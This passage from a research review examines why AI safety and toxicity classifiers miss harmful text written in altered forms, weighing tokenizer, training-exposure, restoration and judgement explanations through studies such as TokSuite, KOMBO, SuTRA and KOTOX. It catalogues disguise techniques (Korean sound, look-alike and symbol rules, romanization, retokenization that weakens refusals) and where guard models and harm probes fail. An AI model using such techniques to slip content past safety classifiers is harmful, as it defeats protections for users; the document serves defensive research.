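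On this view, a classifier should make fewer errors on common ways of writing than on rare ones, and training on one kind of alteration should help mainly with that kind. *BanglaShield* (2026) is consistent with this. A classifier with only 237 million parameters performed stably across native, romanized and code-mixed Bangla, although the romanized and code-mixed prompts were generated automatically.

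It would count against the exposure view if a performance gap remained after extensive training on altered text, or if a model could handle forms it had never seen. *Broken Tokens?* reports the second result. Its models could handle text cut into tokens in unusual ways, although they had never met such cuts in training. The paper traced this ability to instruction tuning, which taught the models to answer requests and contained no unusual cuts. Some robustness therefore comes from something other than exposure, and the defensible claim is that exposure helps with the forms to which a model fails to generalize.

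"Exposure" can also refer to either of two training stages. A guard model usually starts as a general language model trained on a huge amount of web text, then learns to label harm from a much smaller set of examples. The first stage may include a lot of romanized Hindi and the second none. Such a model would have learned what the words mean but not that they can be harmful.

### The restoration view

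Some alterations carry no information that a classifier needs to learn. Gorman and Pinter give the example of the Arabic word for "number", in which one letter can carry two small marks. Two professional collections store these marks in opposite orders, although the word is the same. They argue that developers should apply consistent Unicode normalization to all text. An advantage over extra training is that one rule covers every word, including words that the classifier's training data never contained.

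The restoration view extends this argument from encoding to script and spelling. In the toy example, software turns "doctro" back into "doctor" before the classifier receives it, and the probability returns to 0.92 without any changes to the tokenizer or the weights.

This goes beyond what Gorman and Pinter propose. Normalization follows a fixed table, whereas software that converts romanized Hindi to Devanagari has to guess. Even when the task is only to add missing vowel marks to Hebrew, systems get just over 10 percent of words wrong, according to Gorman and Pinter. If the software turns "doctro" into some harmless word instead, the score falls to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18, slightly lower than if it had left the typo alone.

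Deleting information to make text uniform is also risky. Gorman and Pinter warn against stripping accents, which in Greek would make νόμος ("law") and νομός ("county") identical. A moderation system that did this might be more consistent but unable to make distinctions it needs.

If the software restores a message exactly, the classifier will give it the same label as the standard form, because it receives the same input. This follows logically, so experiments can only test whether real software restores text well enough. The view predicts that restoration closes most of the gap between altered and standard text without increasing false alarms. The view would be wrong if restoration caused about as many errors as it prevented, or if the software "corrected" slang and laughter into words the writer never meant.

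### The judgement view

The toy classifier computes its score directly from tokens, so it cannot represent a word that the model recognizes but does not act on. Suppose it had a middle stage that recognizes words with a strength *r* between 0 and 1. If the safety score depended on that stage, it would be −1.5 + 4r. With "doctro" recognized at 0.9, the score would be 2.1 and the probability 0.89, well above the threshold.

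On the judgement view, the middle stage works and its result doesn't affect the score. The model recognizes "doctro" at 0.9, but training has attached the +4 to the usual token for "doctor" rather than to the recognized word, so the score stays at −1.3. A classifier that didn't understand "doctro" would give the same score, so a tester has to measure understanding separately, for example by asking the model to paraphrase the message.

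In support of this view, *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues from medical messages that models may appear to understand romanized text but still fail to act on it reliably. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) found that open models could often identify the meaning of rewritten requests that they did not respond to appropriately, and that having them decode the text first often restored refusal.

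A likely cause is the two-stage training of guard models. If nearly all the examples labelled for harm are in standard form, the model may learn to associate harm specifically with standard spellings. *Broken Tokens?* reports a similar effect outside safety. Models without instruction tuning seemed to understand questions split into unusual tokens, but took them for misspelled text and produced misspelled nonsense in response.

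*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) is weaker support than it first appears. It tested models on derogatory speech and found that they understood 96.98 percent of the English items and 89.06 percent of the Bangla ones, yet reproduced the offensive word in 92.83 percent of cases in both languages. The models therefore often behaved unsafely even when they understood the text. But the failure rate in English was already so high that it could hardly rise, so the result can't show that a change of writing makes safety judgement worse.

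Understanding is also hard to measure. A model that can decode "doctro" on request may not do so while labelling messages, just as a person who can solve an anagram when asked may skim past one in a newspaper. If so, the model misses altered text partly because it fails to read it, even though it is able to.

One fix is to train the safety score on the meaning the model recognizes, using pairs of standard and altered messages with the same label. Another is to have the model paraphrase each message before judging it. A third is to use a probe on the model's internal activations instead of the model's own decision.

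The probe is hard to get right. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used reworded prompts to test 38 ways of reading harm from the activations of 15 models. At the end of the user's message, the signal was largely independent of the model's decision to refuse, which is what a safety monitor needs. But on these prompts, in every model, a published probe, Latent Guard, ranked harm less well than a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Just before the reply, probes caught 44 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 32 percent for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But that signal mostly followed the model's decision, so it would tend to miss the same messages that the model fails to refuse. Mishra and colleagues did not change the script or split words into letters. The word-frequency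 classifier would probably do much worse on such text because it depends on familiar spellings, so a probe might compare better.

The decisive test of the judgement view uses only messages that the model demonstrably understands in both their original and altered forms. The view is right about those messages if the classifier still misses more of the altered ones, and wrong if it misses both forms equally often.

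### Where the views really part

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. The tokenizer determines which pieces of text the classifier receives, and training determines how the classifier weighs them, so the tokenizer and exposure views can describe two parts of one process. The exposure view is also compatible with the judgement view if the classifier lacked altered text with harm labels. The restoration view is mostly a proposed fix, which someone who holds any of the other three views could adopt.

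That is why successful restoration proves so little about the cause. Turning "doctro" back into "doctor" gives the tokenizer a word it can keep whole, gives the classifier a spelling it knows, and gives the safety judgement the form it responds to. Other experiments separate the views better:

| Experiment | Tokenizer view | Exposure view | Restoration view | Judgement view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
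| Cut the same characters differently | More misses, because meaning is lost | More misses if the pieces are rare in training | No clear prediction | More misses, though the meaning survives |
| Train on labelled altered text, same tokenizer | Much of the gap remains | Gap closes, mainly for the kinds in training | Little need for it | Gap closes, perhaps for other readable spellings too |
| Count only messages the model understands | Gap disappears | Gap remains only if safety training lacked such text | No clear prediction | Gap remains |
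| Restore the exact standard form | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap closes |

They really part on three points:

1. **Whether the meaning is lost.** On the tokenizer view, the model no longer has the telling word. On the judgement view, it does.
2. **Whether training is enough.** If tokenization is the root cause, a classifier with the same tokenizer should stay weak on altered text however many examples it gets. The exposure view predicts the opposite.
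3. **Where to make the repair.** A developer with a limited budget has to choose between a new tokenizer, new training data, software that restores the text, and a change to how the model judges what it has read.

The explanation can differ from message to message. In the hypothetical test described earlier, the classifier flagged 80 of 100 harmful messages in standard form and 50 in altered form. Suppose all 50 were among the original 80, leaving 30 new misses, and the model could correctly paraphrase 12 of those 30. The judgement view would then account for the 12. The other 18 would be failures of reading, and a further experiment, with the same tokenizer and more training, would be needed to tell whether the tokenizer or a lack of exposure caused them.

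## Does the choice of tokenizer alone change robustness?

If tokenization is the root cause of the problem, models that differ only in their tokenizers should lose clearly different amounts of accuracy on altered text. Comparing off-the-shelf models can't test this, because models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen-3 also differ in their training data and amount of training. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained fourteen models that are alike in everything but their tokenizers. Their experiment, TokSuite, is the best evidence so far for this explanation, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

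### Fourteen models, one difference

Each model has the architecture of Llama 3.2 1B, with about one billion parameters apart from its token vectors. All fourteen began from the same random starting values. Because their vocabularies differ, the researchers merged them into one list, assigned every token a random vector, and gave each model the vectors for its own tokens. If "doctor" is a token in two tokenizers, both models started with the same vector for it.

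Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Giving every model the same number of tokens puts byte-level models at a disadvantage, because their tokens hold less text. The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer trained on only 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with XGLM's trained on 477.

The core of the test is 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is" with the options Paris, London, Berlin and Rome. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and rewrote them as real users might, with typos, missing accents, the wrong keyboard or Latin letters in place of the usual script. Together with altered maths and science questions, these made 4,941 items. The models are base models, which only continue text, so a model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest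 probability, adjusted for length.

The results are relative accuracy drops, where 0 means no loss. The drop rarely gets near 1 because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. For example, a model that falls from 84 percent on standard text to the 25 percent expected from guessing has a drop of (84 − 25) ÷ 84 = 0.70.

### What the models lost

The average drop ran from 0.17 for TokenMonster to 0.27 for Tekken. The table shows seven of the fourteen tokenizers.

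| Tokenizer | Accuracy, standard text | Average drop | Unicode styling | Romanized Chinese | Romanized Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| XGLM | 86% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| ByT5 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-3 | 88% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
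| Tekken | 85% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Average of all 14 | 84% | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Unicode styling replaces ordinary letters with variants such as full-width or circled ones. Accuracy on the English questions was about 95 percent in standard form, so a drop of 0.53 leaves roughly 45 percent. XGLM's drop is only 0.11 because its tokenizer applies NFKC normalization. Without the styling column, XGLM's average drop is about 0.23, the same as Llama 3.2's. XGLM's advantage over Llama 3.2 therefore comes from a normalization step that a developer could run before any tokenizer. On styles that NFKC can't undo, such as upside-down letters, XGLM had the largest drop of all fourteen (0.53, against an average of 0.45).

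Accuracy fell sharply with every tokenizer when Chinese was romanized without tone marks. The average drop was 0.60, which left accuracy between 30 and 40 percent, not far above guessing. With tone marks, the average drop was 0.49. Pinyin, the standard romanization, is rare in the training data, which fits the exposure view. Leaving out the tone marks also removes information, since *ma* can then be 妈 ("mother") or 马 ("horse"). No tokenizer can recover that distinction, although the rest of the sentence often makes it clear.

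Other alterations did much less damage. Homoglyphs in English cost 0.11 on average, and code-mixing cost between 0.03 and 0.13, depending on the language.

Some failures occurred even when the tokenizer left words whole. When the researchers changed "the number of days in a week" to "the number of days in a weak", six of the fourteen models got the answer wrong, though "week" and "weak" are both single tokens and a human reader would correct the error from context.

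### Tokenizer or training?

Thirteen of the fourteen average drops lie between 0.22 and 0.27. Altıntaş and colleagues report that most differences between tokenizers are statistically significant, but their checks suggest that the ranking within this group is fragile. They trained the Llama 3.2 version three times from different random starting values and got average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. They also retrained four models on the same text, instead of the same number of tokens. The Llama 3.2 version improved from 0.26 to 0.23, while Comma, previously the best of the four, worsened from 0.22 to 0.24. The ranking is therefore of very little use to a developer choosing between those two tokenizers.

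TokenMonster stands out at 0.17. This is surprising because its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and was built from English text. The researchers speculate that the reason is consistency. Unlike many tokenizers, TokenMonster treats a word the same way with or without a leading space, so the model receives fewer versions of each word.

However, TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on standard text, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Multiplying its 76 percent accuracy by 0.83 gives about 63 percent on altered text. The same calculation gives 65 percent for Qwen-3, despite its much larger drop. These figures are rough because the two averages cover different mixes of questions, but they provide little evidence that TokenMonster's model is more accurate on altered text.

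A side experiment shows the same problem with the measure. The researchers applied a method to the finished Gemma-2 version that calculates its predictions byte by byte, without retraining. The average drop improved from 0.26 to 0.17, but accuracy on standard text fell from 86 to 65 percent, so the model probably got fewer altered questions right than before.

The strongest evidence for the tokenizer view comes from comparing models of different sizes. Llama 3.2 versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, even though accuracy on standard text rose from 78 to 93 percent. Making the model bigger therefore did little for robustness overall, although it reduced the drop in English from noise such as typos and scanning errors from 0.20 to 0.09.

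Longer and more varied training seems to help more. The researchers also tested commercial models that use some of the same tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | TokSuite model | Commercial model | Its accuracy, standard text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (Qwen3-8B) | 87% |
| Gemma-2 | 0.26 | 0.17 (Gemma-2-2B) | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.21 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 75% |

The Qwen comparison is the most informative because the two models are almost equally accurate on standard text. They share a tokenizer, yet one model's drop is less than half as large as the other's. That difference of 0.15 is greater than the 0.10 between the best and worst of the fourteen tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues call such improvements modest and rightly warn that commercial models also differ in size, data and training method. But if the tokenizer were the dominant factor, it is hard to see how a model could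 improve this much while keeping the same one.

Even Qwen3-8B had a drop of 0.30 on Unicode styling, so training had not fully solved the problem. These results suggest that the tokenizer matters, that preprocessing explains some of its effect, and that training matters at least as much as the tokenizer.

### From quiz questions to harmful messages

None of these models is a safety classifier, so a relative drop of 0.24 on the quiz can't be converted into a miss rate. A quiz question tests whether a model can connect "France" to "Paris", while a classifier has to detect whether a message is harmful. That could be easier, because one recognizable word may be enough, or harder, because a weakened signal may fall just below the classifier's fixed threshold.

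Guard models also receive further training on labelled examples. Among the commercial models, instruction tuning reduced the drop for Llama-3.2-1B from 0.21 to 0.16, but made no difference for Llama-3.1-8B and slightly increased the drop for Llama-3.2-3B. No simple correction would turn a base model's result into a guard model's.

The comparison also can't show which part of a tokenizer a developer should change, because real tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, normalization, training text and rules for splitting text into chunks, all at once. Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to others to run an experiment that varies one feature at a time.

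More direct evidence shows that segmentation can affect safety decisions. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) showed that cutting the same string into different tokens can change a guard model's verdict. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that different cuts similarly weakened a chat model's refusals, and that training the model to respond consistently across cuts largely fixed the problem. In most products, though, the service's tokenizer always cuts a given string the same way, and the user can't choose a different cut. These results don't show how often ordinary altered text causes a miss.

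Older work on toxic comments gives some support to the view that the tokenizer affects robustness, but doesn't isolate its effect. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) tested seven hate-speech classifiers and found that those that read characters held up better on altered text than those that read whole words, but other design choices mattered too. *Charformer* (2021) found that character-level models beat T5, which uses subword tokens, on two standard collections of online comments. The comments contain their writers' original misspellings, but without a version of each comment in standard spelling, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from handling them.

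### Letters, syllables and words in Korean

If splitting a word into unfamiliar pieces causes the damage, smaller units should reduce it. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tested this idea with models that turn sentences into vectors, giving similar sentences similar vectors. With character noise, CANINE, a character-level model, kept 70 percent of its performance at judging similarity, while three subword models kept between 49 and 55 percent. When the noise affected whole words instead, all four kept between 85 and 90 percent. This pattern is what the tokenizer explanation would lead us to expect. However, the models shared only their final training, and CANINE's different design and earlier training could also have contributed to the gap.

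Korean allows a closer comparison because a tokenizer can split the same text into letters, syllable blocks or longer pieces. *KOMBO* trained versions of BERT, a common language model, that differed only in these units. All had the same twelve-layer design and used the same 6.2 gigabytes of Korean text. The study fine-tuned each version to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then added random typos to the test sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without typos and then at a typo rate of 40 percent.

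| Units | No typos | Extra letters | Wrong letters | Swapped letters | Missing letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamo | 64.7 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Syllable blocks | 72.6 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Subwords | 73.3 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| KOMBO | 73.8 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 54.5 | 54.9 |

The plain jamo model lost the least accuracy, but mainly because it started out less accurate. Its accuracy was below the subword model's in every column, even with heavy typos. Ranking the models only by relative drop would therefore favor the least accurate classifier.

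Syllable blocks were a better compromise. The model that used them scored slightly below the subword model on text without typos, but above it when typos added or replaced letters. When letters were swapped or missing, the two models scored almost the same.

KOMBO, the researchers' own model, starts from jamo and combines them into syllables. It divides every syllable block into exactly three parts, using an "empty" marker where there is no final consonant, so 하 becomes ㅎ, ㅏ and the marker. A few small layers adjust each letter's vector based on its neighbours. The model then assembles each syllable the way a Korean writer builds a block, adding the vectors of the leading consonant and the vowel, then combining the result with the vector of the final. It passes one vector per syllable to the twelve main layers.

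Replacing the combination step with two general methods designed for English lowered average accuracy on three tasks from about 76 to 65 percent, so access to the letters is evidently not enough on its own. The other versions lack KOMBO's extra layers, so comparing them with KOMBO does not test tokenization alone.

The benefit of smaller units depended on the task. On a test of sentence similarity, when extra letters were added at a 40 percent rate, the subword model's score fell from 76 to 57, while the syllable model's fell only to 66. When the task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, all the versions in the table stayed within about one percentage point of each other at that typo rate, whatever the type of typo. Labeling reviews is arguably closer to safety classification than comparing sentences, because a few strong words often determine the label. If harm detection works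 the same way, changing the tokenizer may improve robustness less than the sentence tests suggest.

The researchers also tested the models on offensive Korean comments as people had posted them. KOMBO had the best F1 on all three collections, beating the next-best version by 0.9 to 1.7 points, a small but useful gain on text close to what a moderator sees. None of the tests used syllables that a writer had split into loose jamo. The models are also far smaller than today's large language models, which may respond differently to jamo typos.

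### Keeping the root of a word intact

Another approach keeps long tokens but cuts words in better places. Hindi *asādhāran* ("extraordinary") consists of *a-* ("not") and *sādhāran* ("ordinary"). Standard BPE cuts it into *asā* and *dhāran*, so the model doesn't receive the token for "ordinary". *SuTRA* (Rathore, Gole and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tokenizer for Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati that cuts after the *a*.

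It works like BPE, with two changes. It never separates a vowel sign from its consonant, and it penalizes joins that cross the boundary between two meaningful parts of a word. Besides a pair's frequency *f*, which is all that ordinary BPE considers, SuTRA counts χ, the number of times that joining the pair would cross such a boundary, and gives the pair this score:

score = f × (1 − χ/f)^γ

The exponent γ sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose one pair occurs 1,000 times and crosses a boundary in 400 of them, while another occurs 500 times and never does. With γ = 3, the first pair scores 1,000 × 0.6³ = 216 and the second scores 500, so the tokenizer joins the second. With γ = 1, the first pair would score 600, and the tokenizer would join it instead. The researchers start with a high γ so that the vocabulary first fills with whole roots, then lower it to allow longer tokens.

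A stability test compared how each tokenizer split 10,000 words per language before and after small changes to the words. The measure was Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct tokens the two splits share divided by the number of distinct tokens that appear in either. For Hindi, the overlap was 0.39 with BPE and 0.88 with SuTRA. The changes also affected the tokens covering the root far less often with SuTRA.

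But stable tokens don't guarantee that a model understands the word. "Doctor" and "doctro" contain the same letters, so a tokenizer that splits them into single letters gets a perfect overlap of 1, but a model may still fail to recognize the typo. An earlier tokenizer in the same comparison, MorphTok, had an overlap of 0.80 for Hindi but found the boundaries between word parts much less accurately than BPE. It also used about twice as many tokens, so its stability probably came from splitting words into very small pieces.

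Rathore and colleagues tested translation but no classifier. They also took their word parts from a dictionary in Devanagari and Gujarati script, so their results don't cover Hindi typed in Latin letters.

*Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a reason not to expect too much from splitting words into meaningful parts. The paper compares 72 small BERT-style models trained for Telugu, Hindi and English with different tokenizers. In Telugu, with the largest vocabulary, plain BPE averaged 65.8 percent over a range of ordinary tasks. Splitting words into meaningful parts before applying BPE raised the average to 67.3 percent at best, while switching to the Unigram algorithm, which uses no knowledge of word parts, raised it to 77.3 percent. A character-level tokenizer averaged 65.7 percent. The tests used standard text, so they don't measure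 robustness, but they suggest that it is worth comparing algorithms before building a dictionary of roots.

### The cost of shorter tokens

A tokenizer with smaller units splits the same text into more tokens. A 100-word message in Farsi is about 194 tokens with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and 772 with ByT5's. Much of a model's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square, or about sixteenfold for four times as many tokens.

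The extra processing matters more for a guard model than for most models because it has to check every message, often before the user gets a reply. Longer sequences also use up more of a model's input limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a guard model could process about 4,100 Farsi words using Llama 3.2's tokenizer and about 1,000 using ByT5's. Even SuTRA used about 10 percent more tokens than BPE for Hindi and 43 percent more for Marathi, although the paper's conclusion describes the number of tokens per word as unchanged.

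Several designs try to get the benefit of small units without the longer sequences. KOMBO merges its letters before the layers that need the most computation, and it trained in about half the time of the strongest subword version. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* keeps ordinary tokens but adds spelling information to each one. It gives every byte its own vector, marks each byte's position in the token, and adds as many as sixteen of these vectors to the token's usual one. The model still receives one vector per token, and its results improved on standard benchmarks as well as on spelling tasks. No one has tested whether this also helps a classifier with altered text.

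Some newer byte-level models learn to group bytes into longer units as they train. Altıntaş and colleagues tested one of these, BLT-1B, and found an average drop of 0.21, no better than the commercial Llama-3.2-1B. They suggest that learned groups of bytes may have the same weakness as learned tokens, since both depend on the spellings in the training data.

Fragmentation can also help detect disguised text. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token, because a BPE tokenizer splits such text into more and shorter tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, "doctor" has six characters per token and "doctro" has three. The check adds almost no computation, since the tokenizer has to run anyway. But like any rule that treats unusual spelling as suspect, it would flag many ordinary messages. A low average might be a reasonable cue to send a message to a slower and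 better classifier, but it would be a bad reason to block the message.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared guard models that differ only in their tokenizers. Such a study would not be especially hard to do, because the fourteen TokSuite models are public and a research team could fine-tune all of them on the same messages, labelled as harmful or harmless, without paying for pretraining. The main limitation is that these models cover only five languages, which do not include Korean, Hindi or Bangla.

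The test set would need both harmful and harmless messages, each in a standard and an altered form with the same wording. To compare the models fairly, the team could set each model's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on standard text, then measure how much the miss rate and false-alarm rate rise on altered text. AUROC would show how much of the lost performance a different threshold could recover.

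The number of harmful messages matters too. With 40, a miss rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which could hide most of the differences between tokenizers. With 1,000, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Each model would also need several training runs, given how much the three Llama 3.2 runs varied.

The most informative version of the experiment would train every model twice, once with only standard labelled text and once with altered text added. If miss rates differed widely between tokenizers in both cases, a developer would have good reason to choose a guard model by its tokenizer. If the differences mostly disappeared after training with altered text, it would make more sense to keep the tokenizer and collect better examples.

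## Does training on disguised Korean text close the gap?

If classifiers miss altered text mainly because they have rarely seen any, training on such text should help even when the tokenizer stays the same. *KOTOX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Korean insults. Training on disguised text raised one classifier's F1 score on such text from 54 to 90 out of 100. This is good evidence that lack of exposure is the main cause. However, the test sentences used the same disguising rules as the training sentences, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle new kinds of disguise.

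### Building the dataset

The researchers started from K/DA, a collection of 7,555 pairs of Korean sentences. Each pair contains a neutral sentence and a toxic version, which a language model wrote in the style of online community posts. Three native speakers checked every pair independently, and all three accepted 5,160. The researchers then removed very short sentences and kept only one toxic version of each neutral sentence, which left 2,294 pairs.

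A program altered each pair three times, applying two, three or four rules picked at random from 17. This produced 6,882 altered pairs, classed as easy, normal or hard. The program used the same rules on both sentences in a pair, so a classifier couldn't learn to treat every disguised sentence as toxic.

The rules fall into five classes:

- **Sound:** 할아버지 ("grandfather") becomes 하라버지, which is closer to how people pronounce it.
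- **Appearance:** 멍멍이 ("doggy") becomes 댕댕이, because 멍 and 댕 look alike. Many Koreans now use the second spelling affectionately.
- **Other scripts and languages:** 수상해 ("suspicious") becomes 水상해, with the Chinese character for "water", which Koreans read as *su*.
- **Spacing and order:** 오랜만에 ("after a long time") becomes 오만랜에, with two syllables swapped.
- **Added symbols:** 정말 고마워 ("thank you so much") becomes 정말 ♡고마워♡.

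Most of the changes in KOTOX are based on sound. No rule simply splits a syllable into its letters (jamo), as in 한 to ㅎㅏㄴ, and loose jamo appear only when a rule replaces part of a syllable with another sign. One rule romanizes some of a sentence's words or syllables, but the dataset has no class of fully romanized sentences. Good results on KOTOX therefore don't establish that a classifier can handle split syllables or romanized Korean.

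### Same tokenizer, different training

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each of three existing toxicity classifiers on standard text, altered text, or both. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average F1 in percent.

| Classifier | Fine-tuned on | Standard text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | Nothing further | 79.28 | 56.80 |
| | Standard text | 95.06 | 53.66 |
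| | Altered text | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| | Both | 96.16 | 88.13 |
| RoBERTa | Nothing further | 33.29 | 33.61 |
| | Standard text | 91.86 | 69.98 |
| | Altered text | 92.02 | 84.97 |
| | Both | 92.68 | 86.94 |
| HateBERT | Nothing further | 36.56 | 36.28 |
| | Standard text | 76.69 | 65.88 |
| | Altered text | 77.19 | 71.65 |
| | Both | 78.44 | 71.32 |

The dataset has as many neutral sentences as toxic ones, so random guessing would give an F1 of about 50. After training on standard text alone, XLM-R, a multilingual model, scored barely higher than that on altered text. Training on altered text reduced the gap between its scores on standard and altered text from 41 points to 7. The tokenizer was the same throughout, so it can't have made most of the altered sentences impossible to classify. This agrees with the TokSuite comparison, in which training mattered at least as much as the choice of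 tokenizer.

The remaining gap in F1 could mean that disguising an insult still more than doubles its chance of getting through. F1 doesn't separate misses from false alarms, but if XLM-R made equal numbers of each, it would miss about 4 percent of toxic sentences in standard form and about 10 percent in altered form.

Training on altered text helped the other two classifiers less. RoBERTa's gap shrank from 22 points to 7, and HateBERT's from 11 to about 6. HateBERT's gap started small only because it classified standard Korean poorly.

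No classifier got worse on standard text after training only on altered text. This may be because the rules leave many words intact, so the altered sentences also teach a model some ordinary Korean.

The altered training set was also three times the size of the standard one, with 5,505 pairs against about 1,835. An experiment with HateBERT helps separate the effect of size from that of alteration. Training on only the easy altered pairs, which equal the standard pairs in number, raised F1 on altered text from 65.9 to 69.1, while training on all three levels raised it to 71.7. More than half of HateBERT's gain therefore remained when the training sets were the same size. The researchers did not publish the same comparison for XLM-R, whose gain was much larger.

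One entry in the paper's full results must be wrong. For XLM-R trained on standard text, it lists standard deviations of 47.56 on standard text and 27.19 on altered text. Three scores between 0 and 100 that average 95.06 can't have a standard deviation above about 9. The other classifiers show the same pattern without this problem, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the 41-point gap needs to be measured again before anyone relies on its size.

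Lee and colleagues also compared classification with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, but published the comparison only as a chart without printed scores.

### Spaces and symbols

When trained and tested on the easy pairs, HateBERT made errors most often on sentences with changed spacing or added symbols. Rules that follow regular Korean pronunciation, such as the one that produces 하라버지, caused fewer errors.

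The researchers attribute the spacing errors to tokenization, because moving a space also changes where tokens begin and end. These errors remained after training, which gives some support to a mild version of the tokenizer view. But HateBERT is an English model. A model trained on a lot of Korean might make different errors, because Korean writers are often inconsistent about spaces and the model would have seen many variants.

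Another language model, which the researchers trained to restore standard Korean, undid both kinds of change relatively easily. It removed symbols almost perfectly and did better on spacing than on most other rules. The changes that confuse a classifier may therefore be quite different from those that make a sentence hard to read, and a developer could fix some of the worst errors with simple text cleaning.

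### New combinations, but no new rules

The test sentences did not just repeat patterns from the training set. The 2,294 hard pairs use 2,079 different combinations of rules, so at least four in five have a combination that no other hard pair shares. Training on lightly disguised text also helped with heavily disguised text. HateBERT scored 66.3 on the hard pairs after training on the easy ones, compared with 63.0 after training on standard text and 68.2 after training on the hard pairs.

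But all three levels use the same 17 rules, and people who want to evade a filter can invent others. If the exposure view is right, training will help mainly with the kinds of alteration in the training data. A better test would be to train a classifier on four of the five classes and measure its miss rate on the fifth. KOTOX is well suited to this because it records which rules the program applied to each pair.

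A classifier might also rely on clues other than the words, such as sentence length. In all nine pairs that Lee and colleagues print as examples, the toxic sentence is longer than the neutral one. If that holds across the dataset, a classifier could get many labels right from length alone. XLM-R can't have relied on length after training on standard text, because most of the rules barely change a sentence's length and its score on altered text still collapsed. But training on altered text might have led it to use length, which remains useful when the words are hard to recognize. Testing the classifier on pairs of equal length would show whether it did.

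The choice of classifiers also limits what the results show about Korean services. HateBERT's developers built it for English, using abusive posts from Reddit. It is less clear which model the paper calls RoBERTa. The name and one description suggest an English model, but the link and the appendix point to a multilingual one based on XLM-R. The paper also states that none of the three models was pretrained on Korean. This is wrong for XLM-R, whose developers pretrained it on text in 100 languages, including Korean. That may be one reason XLM-R gained so much from a few thousand examples.

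Finally, KOTOX contains insults and their neutral counterparts, but a guard model also has to recognize requests for dangerous help, which may contain no offensive words. Learning to spot a misspelled insult may not help much with those requests.

### Human readers and real reviews

KOTOX also includes a reading test, in which people and models tried to restore disguised neutral sentences to standard Korean. The researchers scored the answers with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters an answer shares with the correct sentence. A perfect match scores 100.

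| Reader | chrF |
|---|---|
| People | 82.13 |
| GPT-4.1, with five examples | 52.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on KOTOX | 36.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without examples | 15.31 |

An earlier version of the paper reports a score of only 23.07 for GPT-4.1, so this model's score is less certain than the others. Even the higher figure is far below the human readers' score.

Most of the disguised text is therefore readable, at least for people used to Korean internet writing. The validators included two people with a background in Korean language and literature and three doctoral students in computing, and all had 6 to 13 years' experience of online communities. An older reader who never visits them might do much worse.

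When the fine-tuned Qwen model failed, it usually wrote fluent Korean with the wrong meaning. For example, it turned 씨푸드 (the English word "seafood" in Hangul) into 소고기 ("beef"). Unrestored signs remained in only about 1 percent of its answers. Sentences with loose jamo or foreign signs inside syllables were among the hardest, because the model often deleted the damaged word or guessed another, as when it turned a disguised spelling of 넷플릭스 ("Netflix") into 내부 ("inside").

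XLM-R reached an F1 of 90 on altered text that a much larger model could not restore because a classifier needs only enough clues to choose between two labels, while restoration requires every word. One recognizable insult can determine the label of an otherwise unreadable sentence, so a high F1 on KOTOX does not prove that a classifier understands the disguised sentences.

In a related task, models had to restore a toxic sentence and make it polite at the same time. The most common failure was to fix the spelling and keep the insult. About 80 percent of the answers were closer to the original toxic sentence than to the polite version.

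All the text in KOTOX's classification tests came from the program. Its only test on disguised text from real writers uses 144 reviews and measures restoration, not detection. KOTOX therefore gives no miss rate for disguises that people actually use.

### Korean guard models

Korean companies have released several guard models since 2025. Most of them were trained on far more Korean data than the classifiers in KOTOX, so they might already handle altered text well. Their developers have published many test results, but hardly any show how the models perform on altered text.

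**Kanana Safeguard.** Kakao (2025), the company behind Korea's main messaging app, released three open models under this name. One detects harmful content in prompts and replies, another legal and policy risks in prompts, and the third attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. In *AI’s self-protection system*, Kakao gives altered spelling as a reason for using a language model instead of a word list. People could get past a list by changing a word slightly, but a language model "can understand the meaning of these modified words". This is plausible, but Kakao gives no figures. A hosting page for the main model, *kanana-safeguard-8b* (2025), mentions only strong results on internal Korean data.

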